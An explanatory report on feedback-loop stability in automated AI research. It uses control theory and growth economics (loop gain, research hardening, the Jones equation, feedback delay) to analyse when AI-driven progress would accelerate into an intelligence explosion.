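# Feedback loop stability in automated AI research

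## AI research as a feedback loop

In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the scientific and engineering work that produces new AI systems. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

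More capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as one of its inputs. Engineers use control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with these loops, to work out whether a given loop will grow out of control or settle down.

### Once round the pipeline

An improvement to an AI model starts as an idea, such as a change to the training procedure that might give the same result with less computation. A person or a model designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on a small model and reads the results. If the change helps, the developers combine it with many others in a full training run, which uses far more chips and produces a successor model. They evaluate the successor and, if it passes, give it to their own staff as a research tool. The successor then helps to find, code and test the next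 idea, so the output of the research becomes an input to it.

Researchers at the leading AI companies commonly start using a new model before its public release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop that brought company staff together with outside experts. At that time, models helped most with engineering tasks such as writing code, monitoring experiments and fixing bugs, while humans still mostly chose the hypotheses and interpreted odd results. One participant had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Models also graded other models' answers and filtered training data.

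AI help with research has since grown. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI help with code, with substantial uncertainty.

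Only some of what AI contributes to research helps improve its successor. If a model writes ten times as much code and nobody can test the surplus, the successor gains little from it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the share that carries through as a separate quantity, which this report calls pass-through. Pass-through is distinct from the degree of automation. It can be high in a laboratory full of human reviewers if they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently, and low in a fully autonomous workflow if most of the output fails evaluation.

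### Positive and negative feedback

A system is closed-loop if its outputs affect its inputs, and open-loop otherwise. A language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same while people use it is roughly open-loop, and it cannot improve itself. But, as the forum essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out, people keep improving such models, and the people and the model together form a closed loop. So it makes more sense to look for the loop in the whole research organisation than in any one model.

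Negative feedback opposes a change, while positive feedback reinforces it, whether or not the result is good. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room near a set temperature, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. Positive feedback occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone, so the sound quickly grows into a howl.

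The microphone also serves to explain four terms from control theory.

*Gain* is the strength of a signal after one trip around the loop, relative to its strength before. If a click returns from the loudspeaker at half its original loudness, it returns at a quarter the next time, then an eighth, and dies away. If it returns even slightly louder than it started, it grows louder each round. Positive feedback alone therefore doesn't produce a howl, and most amplified rooms constantly have some that nobody notices.

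*Delay* is how long one trip round the loop takes. Sound crosses three metres of air in about nine milliseconds. If it returns ten percent stronger each time, it doubles after a little over seven trips, or about a sixteenth of a second, which is why a howl seems to come from nowhere. Burtsev's scenarios assume that an improvement in AI takes half a year to return as faster research, so seven trips take more than three years. Delay causes a different problem in a thermostat, because a radiator that stays hot after the heating goes off will heat the room past the set temperature.

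*Saturation* stops the howl from growing. Near its maximum output, the amplifier can no longer add strength on each pass, so the noise holds at a steady volume. A research loop saturates when one of its steps nears a limit, for example when AI agents propose more experiments than the available chips can run.

*Stability* describes the response to a small disturbance. A stable loop absorbs it. An unstable loop magnifies it until something else intervenes, usually saturation.

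AI research has both positive and negative feedback. Better models make research more productive, which speeds up further progress. But researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so the remaining problems get harder with each advance, which slows progress. In this report, recursive gain is the first effect and research hardening is the second. Loop gain is recursive gain divided by research hardening.

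### What "stable" means when the thing is growing

A thermostat's feedback loop is stable if it returns the room to a set temperature. AI capability has no such set point, and it has been rising for years. Nobody expects it to stop, so stability in AI research cannot mean constant capability.

Burtsev takes the expected path as the reference and considers a small push away from it, a standard method in the study of dynamical systems. Suppose, in an invented example, that successive models are expected to score 100, 120, 140 and 160 on some test, but a lucky discovery lifts the second model to 125, five points above its expected score. In a stable loop this lead shrinks, perhaps to four points in the third model and just over three in the fourth. In an unstable loop it grows, perhaps to six points and then about seven. By the tenth model, when the expected score is 280, the lead is less than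 one point in the stable loop and more than twenty in the unstable one.

When one of two otherwise identical laboratories gets ahead through a lucky discovery, its lead can shrink even though the discovery isn't forgotten, because problems harden as research advances. The leading laboratory is working on harder problems that the other will reach only later, so its next steps are smaller and the other catches up. The lead lasts and grows only if the better model adds more to research productivity than the harder problems take away.

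In both versions of the example, the scores rise by about twenty points per model at first, so the two are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. The main practical consequence of the definition is that a stable loop can progress fast, so fast progress is not by itself evidence of an unstable one. A company that doubles its staff and its chips will speed up regardless of its loop gain.

Feedback can still speed up AI progress when the loop is stable. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the loop remains stable throughout, yet feedback brings forward the date at which AI reaches a high capability mark from year 96 to year 74. Burtsev chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism, so the years are not a forecast, but the qualitative point does not depend on them. Conversely, a loop that has only just become unstable magnifies pushes so slowly that it may look like ordinary progress for some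 time.

### Three uses of computing power

Chips come into the pipeline in several places, and discussions of "compute" (computing power) often run these together. *Training compute* goes into the final run that produces a model. *Experiment compute* goes into trying out ideas, including the many that fail. Then there is the compute that runs the AI researchers themselves, since every line of code an agent writes and every result it reads takes chip time. The technical word for running a finished model is inference, so this last kind is inference compute for research. (Chips that serve paying customers are a separate matter. They affect research through the money they bring in.)

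*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Josh You's estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 percent went into experiments, broadly understood as training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. There are almost no figures for the share used to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without the starting share, we cannot tell whether that part is now large.

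Compute for training, inference and experiments affects the loop at different points. Extra training compute makes the next model more capable even without new ideas, so it is an input from outside the loop. Extra inference compute lets a laboratory run more AI researchers or let the same number think for longer. Extra experiment compute lets it test more ideas from its human and AI researchers. These uses compete for a limited number of chips. A laboratory that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have plenty of hypotheses but no compute left to test them.

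Research can also increase what each chip can achieve. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute a given capability requires, so when it doubles, the same capability needs half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Much of the work on feedback in AI research concerns algorithmic efficiency because it can improve without more chips.

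### From Good's argument to stability models

The idea of the loop is much older than the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process repeats. Each system builds a successor that is better at building systems than it was.

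Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Being better at design does not guarantee that the next improvement will be as large as the last, because it may be harder to find. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that the argument also needs the premise that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it in a collection of such formulations. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good in economic terms. If ideas become harder to find, or if an input such as chips or data runs short, even a machine that does all the research might not set off an explosion.

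The best-known analogy for this argument comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which compares AI to the pile of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team sustained a nuclear chain reaction in 1942. A chain reaction depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might cross a similar threshold and then make a huge jump in intelligence.

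AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the nuclear analogy for AI concerns a single pile going from almost inert to highly reactive as its builders add material. The analogy is often misread as being about how much more powerful atomic bombs were than earlier explosives.

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction works well for the threshold, which most later models have, but less well for suddenness, since even a nuclear reaction can grow slowly after crossing the threshold. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the multiplication factor of Fermi's pile as 1.0006. At that value, the reaction takes more than a thousand generations of neutrons to double. At 1.02, the value given for a hypothetical accident, it takes 35. A factor above 1 means the reaction will keep growing, but how fast it grows depends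 on how far the factor is above 1 and how long each generation takes.

In the pile, the arrangement of uranium and graphite sets the multiplication factor, and the neutrons multiply. In AI research, capability is what grows, and its growth also strengthens or weakens the loop. Unlike neutrons, capability can also be put to other uses. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *recursion magic* made this point about office workers with better computer tools. If all of them had to spend their time making still better tools, a ten percent gain in productivity would be enough to keep the process going, but in a real economy most of them do something else. An AI company likewise devotes much of its models' capability to serving customers, which contributes to research only indirectly.

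In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky moved the argument beyond images by recasting it as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability results from using a given amount of ability to make better minds. Economists then added AI to their growth equations. Two papers connected these lines of work in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues used economics to ask when progress would accelerate by itself, while Burtsev asked when small disturbances grow, drawing on the theory of systems with delays. They independently reached closely related conditions, each with a threshold at 1.

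### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

The subject is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that Yudkowsky popularised and may have coined. People mean different things by it, so it is not much use for exact work. Researchers at METR found that people agree RSI involves models' abilities feeding back into the improvement of models, but disagree about how much feedback counts. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, count any amount. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and AISI reports a similar usage. The METR researchers place Nathan Lambert in a third group, which requires faster-than-exponential growth. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

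Some of the disagreement is about what "self" refers to. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI, from a "hard" version, in which an AI rewrites its own design while keeping its memories and goals. The research literature does little to clarify the term. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

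People who agree on all the facts about a laboratory can still disagree about whether RSI is under way there, because they define it differently. If agents write most of the code, people choose the projects, and progress is faster than it was two years ago, RSI is under way by the loosest definition but not by Favaro and Clark's. By the definition that requires faster-than-exponential growth, nobody can say without measurements.

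The METR researchers responded by dropping RSI as a technical term and asking how strong the feedback is. The rest of this report asks whether the research loop makes a lead grow or fade when AI capability gets slightly ahead of its expected path, and what could change the answer. The degree of automation does not determine the answer. Leads can fade even under full automation if research gets harder quickly enough, and they can grow while people still do part of the work.

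This report uses Cunningham and colleagues' definitions for two stronger outcomes. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, is a solution of the equations in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No physical system could follow such a solution to the end. A loop can also magnify small leads for a while without coming anywhere near such a solution.

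## Loop gain and the threshold for acceleration

A better AI model speeds up research, while harder problems slow it down. To find out which effect is stronger, we need to measure both on the same scale. Economists have had an equation for the slowing effect since the 1990s, and adding AI to it takes only one more step.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress that most models of automated AI research now start from. Written for AI, it is

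dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers working at once. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

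The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β were 0, a fixed staff could keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. With β = 0.5, a fixed staff's growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time A doubles, so steady growth needs a growing staff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that this fits the history of the wider economy, where growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

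For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labour therefore produces λ/β doublings of A. Many papers call this ratio r. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines it without the equation, as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2.

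### AI as a researcher

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways in which a rise in A could add to research labour when AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If A measures how efficiently the models run, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently they train, doubling it produces more capable researchers, and one has to assume that this is worth as much as doubling their number, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". They also leave out any shortage of data or experimental compute.

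In both cases research labour is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L in the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β), with a different constant c. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so progress speeds up with no outside help.

Forethought's report on AI R&D automation gives a numerical example of this. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the developers can run two such systems on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, the four systems need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes a month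 and a half and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings, including the first, would then take a total of eight months.

Research gets harder as the workforce grows, so each doubling of the workforce takes more papers than the last. Progress slows if the number needed more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

### Elasticities round the loop

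Full automation is a special case. In most laboratories, a better algorithm affects the next discovery only if it makes a model more capable and that model makes the research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues describe these effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed.

Suppose that a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models two percent more capable, on some scale, and that each one percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.15 percent. Then that one percent rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along its path, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

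The product also doesn't depend on the scale used for AI capability, which is convenient because there is no agreed way to measure it. If we squared every capability score, the first elasticity would double to 4, the second would halve to 0.075, and the product would still be 0.3.

A also affects its own improvement directly, because later discoveries build on earlier ones and because the easy ones are made first. In the Jones equation this direct elasticity is 1−β, or 0.5 in the example. Adding the indirect effect of 0.3 gives a *total elasticity* of 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the total elasticity exceeds 1.

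The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. If a one percent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than one percent, the growth rate rises. If it raises dA/dt by less than one percent, as in the example, the growth rate falls and A grows more slowly than an exponential. At a loop gain of exactly 1, growth is exponential. This assumes that outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay constant.

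If A contributes to its own improvement through several paths, the strengths of those paths add together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory that also covers loops through other industries and through money, which a later section discusses.

Subtracting the direct effect from both sides of the condition shows that the product around the loop, the recursive gain g, must exceed β, the research hardening h. The loop gain is the ratio R = g/h. The total elasticity is 1 + g − h, which is above 1 exactly when R is above 1. In the example, g is 0.3 and h is 0.5, so R is 0.6.

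### A small push

Burtsev derives the threshold differently, by examining what happens to a small lead over the expected path. The full model includes the delay before an improvement speeds up research, but the threshold is easier to derive without that delay.

Let x stand for capability. Burtsev writes the speed of progress as a product of three factors:

dx/dt = (resources) × (ease of the remaining problems) × (boost from AI)

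As x rises, ease falls at a proportional rate h and the boost rises at a proportional rate g, where g counts only the share of the gain that passes through to the successor model.

Now give the laboratory a small lead. Its problems are slightly harder, which lowers its speed by the fraction h × lead. Its AI is slightly better, which raises its speed by the fraction g × lead. If the expected path is moving at speed v, the lead therefore changes at the rate

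d(lead)/dt = v × (g − h) × lead

The lead grows if g is larger than h and shrinks if g is smaller. When h is positive, the condition for growth is R = g/h > 1.

This can be compared with the Jones equation by measuring capability, x, as the natural logarithm of A. The speed of x is then the growth rate of A, which under full automation is c × A^λ × A^(−β). The factor A^λ is the boost from AI, so g = λ, and A^(−β) is the ease of the remaining problems, so h = β. Loop gain, R, is therefore λ/β, which is Forethought's r. When AI does only part of the research, g is smaller than λ, so R is smaller than r. If nothing else changes, R in the running example rises from 0.6 while people still do much of the work to 1.2 once AI does all of it.

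With constant outside inputs and no delay, a laboratory's small lead over a rival grows under the same condition that makes progress accelerate. The rival reaches the leader's current position a little later, so a laboratory that is one month ahead stays one month ahead. Its lead in capability grows when progress is speeding up, because each month adds more capability than the last, and shrinks when progress is slowing down.

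The logarithm matters because it tracks the ratio between two levels of A, not the difference. Suppose two laboratories each have a total elasticity of 0.8, and one starts with ten percent more algorithmic efficiency than the other. The difference between them in raw units of A keeps widening while the ratio shrinks towards 1, so even this fizzling loop would look unstable on a raw scale. Toby Ord of Oxford University explains a similar confusion about chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Unlike chess skill, algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of compute saved, so "ten percent ahead" has a definite meaning.

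### A worked example

If p is the total elasticity and units are chosen so that the constant is 1, the equation is dA/dt = A^p, where t is time in years. Starting from A = 1, the exact solutions are A = (1 + 0.2t)^5 for p = 0.8, A = e^t for p = 1, and A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10) for p = 1.1. If research hardening is 0.5, as before, these correspond to loop gains of 0.6, 1 and 1.2.

| Total elasticity p | Loop gain R | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 9 years |
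|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 32 | 172 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

With p = 1.1, the growth rate of A doubles over the first five years, and A becomes infinite at year ten. With p = 0.8, the growth rate halves over the same five years.

After one year the highest value is about 15 percent above the lowest, well within the error of most measures of AI progress. After five years it is 32 times the lowest.

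### Acceleration and explosion

With p = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the model reaches infinity at year ten. This requires p to stay above 1 by a fixed margin forever.

Progress can also speed up for ever without becoming infinite at any date. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × log A. Its total elasticity is 1 + 1/log A (for A above 1), which is always greater than 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These terms approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A is finite at every date. By Cunningham and colleagues' definitions, this is self-sustaining acceleration but not an intelligence explosion.

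Explosive and non-explosive growth can look alike over a short stretch. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measuring total elasticity over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A value above 1 is still limited evidence for one, because it shows that progress is speeding itself up over that range.

Human population growth accelerated until the 1960s and has slowed since. According to Forethought's article on whether AI progress will accelerate, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas about farming, which fed more people. According to the article, any accelerating process should turn out to be one part of an S-shaped curve.

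Even a true infinity might be harmless, depending on the metric. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average working time between mistakes becomes infinite, but this only means that its accuracy on those tasks has reached 100 percent.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. By that standard, loop gain above 1 may not be necessary. Forethought's report on R&D automation works through a case with r = 0.7, in which AI has just taken over all the research. Software capacity first doubles in a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, capacity grows about thirtyfold in under a year.

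### What feedback does below the threshold

A single push fades when R is below 1. A sustained one does not, and feedback makes it larger.

Suppose staff and chips grow at a rate that would, without any feedback from AI, double A once a year. With R = 0.6, that doubling improves AI research enough to support another 0.6 of a doubling each year. This in turn supports 0.36 of a doubling, then 0.216, and so on. The sum is

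1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Once its growth rate has settled, A doubles two and a half times a year. Its growth would slow without the growth in staff and chips, because the loop amplifies that outside growth but can't replace it.

The multiplier 1/(1−R) rises steeply near the threshold, from 2.5 at R = 0.6 to 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. Engineers measure the distance from the threshold by the *gain margin*, the factor by which loop gain could rise before it reaches 1. The gain margin is about 1.7 at R = 0.6 and 1.1 at 0.9. A laboratory with a small gain margin would see large benefits from AI research but have little room for error in its estimate of R.

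### Why money changes the speed and not the gain

In Burtsev's equation for a lead, the speed v multiplies both g and h, so increasing v doesn't change their ratio. A laboratory that doubles its budget gets the benefits of better AI sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the Jones equation, more money raises the constant in front but doesn't change the exponents.

Changing the constant can have a large effect on speed. In the worked example with p = 0.8, doubling the constant raises A after five years from 32 to 243. The p = 1 loop on the original budget reaches 148 in that time and catches up only during the seventh year. Until then, ranking the two loops by progress would put their loop gains in the wrong order. With p = 1.1, doubling the constant moves the point at which A becomes infinite from year ten to year five.

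This result assumes that the money speeds up everything equally. Burtsev notes that extra compute can also strengthen the gain, raise pass-through or shorten the development cycle. If AI-written code is piling up because there are no chips to test it on, buying chips lets more of it reach the next model, which raises R.

### Five things a brake can do

Many things could slow automated research, and the equations separate five effects that people often discuss as if they all worked in the same way.

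| What the brake does | What happens to R | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the gain | Falls | Reviewers have no time to check the extra code that a better model writes |
| Raises the hardening | Falls | The easy improvements to a training method run out |
| Lengthens the delay | No change, but leads grow or fade more slowly | Each training run takes longer |
| Imposes a ceiling | Little change until capability nears the limit | The power supply cannot support models above a certain size |
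| Only reduces speed | No change | A budget cut slows every part of the research equally |

Comparing a laboratory's progress with two models on equally hard problems shows whether it has lost gain or speed. For example, a laboratory might complete ten units of work a month with the old model and twelve with the new one. If a budget cut reduces these rates to five and six, the new model still increases output by 20 percent, so the gain is unchanged. If instead human reviewers can approve only ten units a month, the laboratory completes ten with either model. Its speed with the old model is unchanged, but the gain is lost because the new model no longer increases output.

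Some brakes do more than one of these things. A shortage of chips might slow all research, hold back pass-through and limit the size of the largest model.

Over a long enough period, only brakes on R matter, because reducing speed just delays the outcome. In the example with p = 1.1, halving the speed delays the point at which A becomes infinite from year ten to year twenty, whereas cutting the gain from 0.6 to 0.5 removes it. But halving the speed keeps A lower than cutting the gain does for almost sixteen years. After five years, A is about 18 with half the speed and 148 with the lower gain. Someone who wants time to prepare might reasonably prefer the speed brake, provided they know that the system is still above the threshold.

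### How much one number can describe

The obvious objection to the derivation of R is that it treats a complicated curve as a straight line, when in real research capability has many dimensions and discoveries arrive in jumps.

The linear approximation is the easier part to defend, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The equation for a lead is therefore accurate for small leads over short periods. Burtsev presents the result as a local one, and it does not imply that growth continues indefinitely. The loop gain can change as capability advances. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75, rises above 1 as pass-through improves, and later falls back. A loop that damps small advances in capability might therefore not damp a large one, because a major breakthrough could raise capability to a level where R is above 1.

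Describing capability by one number is a more serious simplification. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones enter the loop. AI could therefore improve at an accelerating rate at writing and optimising code, where results are easy to check, while improving only gradually at messier work. R gives some information about progress in narrow capabilities but very little about progress in broad ones. Davidson and colleagues' theory allows for many interacting quantities and still has a threshold at which the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns.

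Even A is hard to define precisely. Chan and colleagues write that it should cover both doing old tasks with less compute and doing new tasks, and that it is "currently unclear" how to weigh the two. An estimate of R based only on training efficiency could therefore be too high or too low for the research workforce as a whole.

The Jones equation also assumes fixed exponents. Forethought's report argues that each doubling of total effort yields a set number of doublings in performance, mainly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs have followed a similar pattern for decades as total production grew. The report acknowledges that this assumption is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn its analysis. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here. An AI company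 might also go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional model is used to predict an explosion from past trends. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns to research must be strong enough. Limits on parallel work are a reason to doubt that inference, because λ could be much lower for a million researchers than for a thousand.

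These objections are most serious for forecasts that hold the exponents fixed over a long period. Cunningham and colleagues' condition assumes much less, because it uses only the elasticities at a given moment, whatever the shape of the underlying equation. It can therefore hold this year and fail next year. Multiplying elasticities along a path doesn't require fixed exponents either, and neither does the distinction between going faster and having a higher loop gain. But predicting a date, such as year ten in the worked example, does require them. In that example, A would have to grow ten-billion-fold by year nine with p still at exactly 1.1, and nobody has measured these exponents over anything like that range.

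## How delay changes the loop

In the derivations so far, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone makes it. In practice, developers usually have to build it into a successor model first, which takes months. Delay can make a thermostat overshoot its target, but it has a milder effect on a self-reinforcing loop.

### What makes up the delay

The feedback delay τ (tau) is the time from when a laboratory has an improvement to when that improvement speeds up its research. Experiments, training, testing, release and adoption all add to it. A training method that helps a small model may not help a big one, so researchers repeat their experiments at larger scales. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write that before the final run, companies also generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. The final run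 took about three months for a leading model in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). After the model passes its tests, staff still need time to learn what it does well and to change their tools and habits.

The delay depends on the kind of improvement. A better prompt can reach every researcher in a day, while a new model architecture has to wait for the next full training run. Burtsev's estimate of six months for the full loop is a plausible guess, not a measurement. If training took three of those months, making it instant would only halve the delay.

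### The equation with a delay

With the delay included, Burtsev's equation for a small lead is

d(lead)/dt = −v × h × (lead now) + v × g × (lead a time τ ago)

Here v is the current speed of progress, h is research hardening and g is recursive gain. The hardening term has no delay, because a laboratory that gets ahead faces the harder problems immediately. The boost from AI depends on the laboratory's lead half a year ago, because the models its researchers use contain only the improvements made by then.

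To solve the equation, suppose that the lead grows at a steady rate λ, so that it is proportional to e^(λt). (This λ is a growth rate, unrelated to the exponent on research labour in the Jones equation.) The lead was then smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ) one delay ago. Putting this into the equation, and writing g as h × R, gives what mathematicians call the characteristic equation:

λ + vh = vhR e^(−λτ)

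The product vh is the rate at which a lead would fade if AI gave research no boost, and R is the loop gain.

At the threshold a lead neither grows nor fades, so λ is zero. The exponential then equals 1 for any delay, and the equation reduces to R = 1. If R is above 1, the right side is larger than the left at λ = 0. As λ rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet at some positive growth rate.

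If R is below 1, a lead can never exceed its previous peak. At the peak, hardening shrinks the lead at a rate of vh times its size. The boost comes from an earlier lead that was no larger, so it increases the current lead at no more than vhR times its size, which is less. This holds for any delay and rules out growing oscillations. A laboratory therefore can't make an unstable loop stable just by taking longer over each model, although deliberate waiting periods can still provide more time.

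### A limit on how fast leads can grow

The characteristic equation can also be written as

e^(λτ) = R × vh/(λ + vh)

The left side is the factor by which a lead grows during one trip round the loop. For a growing lead, the fraction on the right is below 1, so the growth factor is less than R. Taking logarithms gives λ < ln(R)/τ.

With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, a lead can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, or by a factor of 2.25 a year (λ = 0.81 a year). Extra money can bring the rate closer to this limit, but can push it past the limit only by shortening the delay or raising R.

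The table shows how the growth rate depends on delay and research speed when R is 1.5.

| Case | vh (per year) | Delay (years) | Growth rate of a lead (per year) | Time for a lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| Half a year of delay | 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 20 months |
| The same delay, research twice as fast | 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 15 months |
| Half the delay, research at its original speed | 2 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 14 months |
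| Research twice as fast and half the delay | 4 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 10 months |

Half a year of delay cuts the growth rate by more than half. Doubling the speed of research and halving the delay raise it by similar amounts at first, but faster research alone can never raise the rate above 0.81, while a shorter delay alone can bring it close to 1.0.

A value of 2 for vh describes very fast research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. On the logarithmic scale, v is then about 1.1, and with h = 0.5, as in the earlier examples, vh is only about 0.55. The growth rate is then 0.27 without delay and 0.20 with a half-year delay. Delay matters most when research is fast compared with the time it takes to produce a successor. Burtsev notes that other limits, such as how many people or agents can usefully work in parallel, might take effect before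 research gets that fast.

Delay also makes an unstable loop harder to recognise. With vh back at 2 and R = 1.1, half a year of delay lengthens the doubling time of a lead from three and a half years to more than seven.

Early measurements can even make an unstable loop look stable. Suppose that R is 1.5 and a sudden discovery puts a laboratory ten percent ahead. For the first six months, the laboratory faces harder problems without help from a better model, and its lead falls to under four percent. The loop would look stable at that point, but the lead recovers to about seven percent by the end of the first year and passes ten percent after almost two years.

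### When the correction is late

In Burtsev's equation, only the reinforcing effect is late. A late correction is more dangerous, because it can cause instability by itself. The simplest equation for it is

dy/dt = −k × y(t − τ)

where y is the distance from a target and k is the strength of the correction. Without delay, y shrinks smoothly to zero for any positive k, and a stronger correction just gets it there sooner. With delay, the outcome depends on k multiplied by τ.

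According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), if kτ is between 1/e (about 0.37) and π/2 (about 1.57), y overshoots the target and swings back and forth, but the swings die away. Above π/2, they grow without limit. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both boundaries with elementary mathematics and shows that y settles fastest without overshooting when kτ is exactly 1/e. That value also appears in studies of how houseflies and tiger beetles steer during a chase.

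The figure π/2 comes from the borderline case, in which y keeps swinging at a constant size. Here y falls fastest as it crosses zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. The correction pushes y down hardest when the delayed signal peaks, so the delay must be a quarter of a cycle. The swing has a period of 2π/k, so τ is π/(2k) and kτ is π/2.

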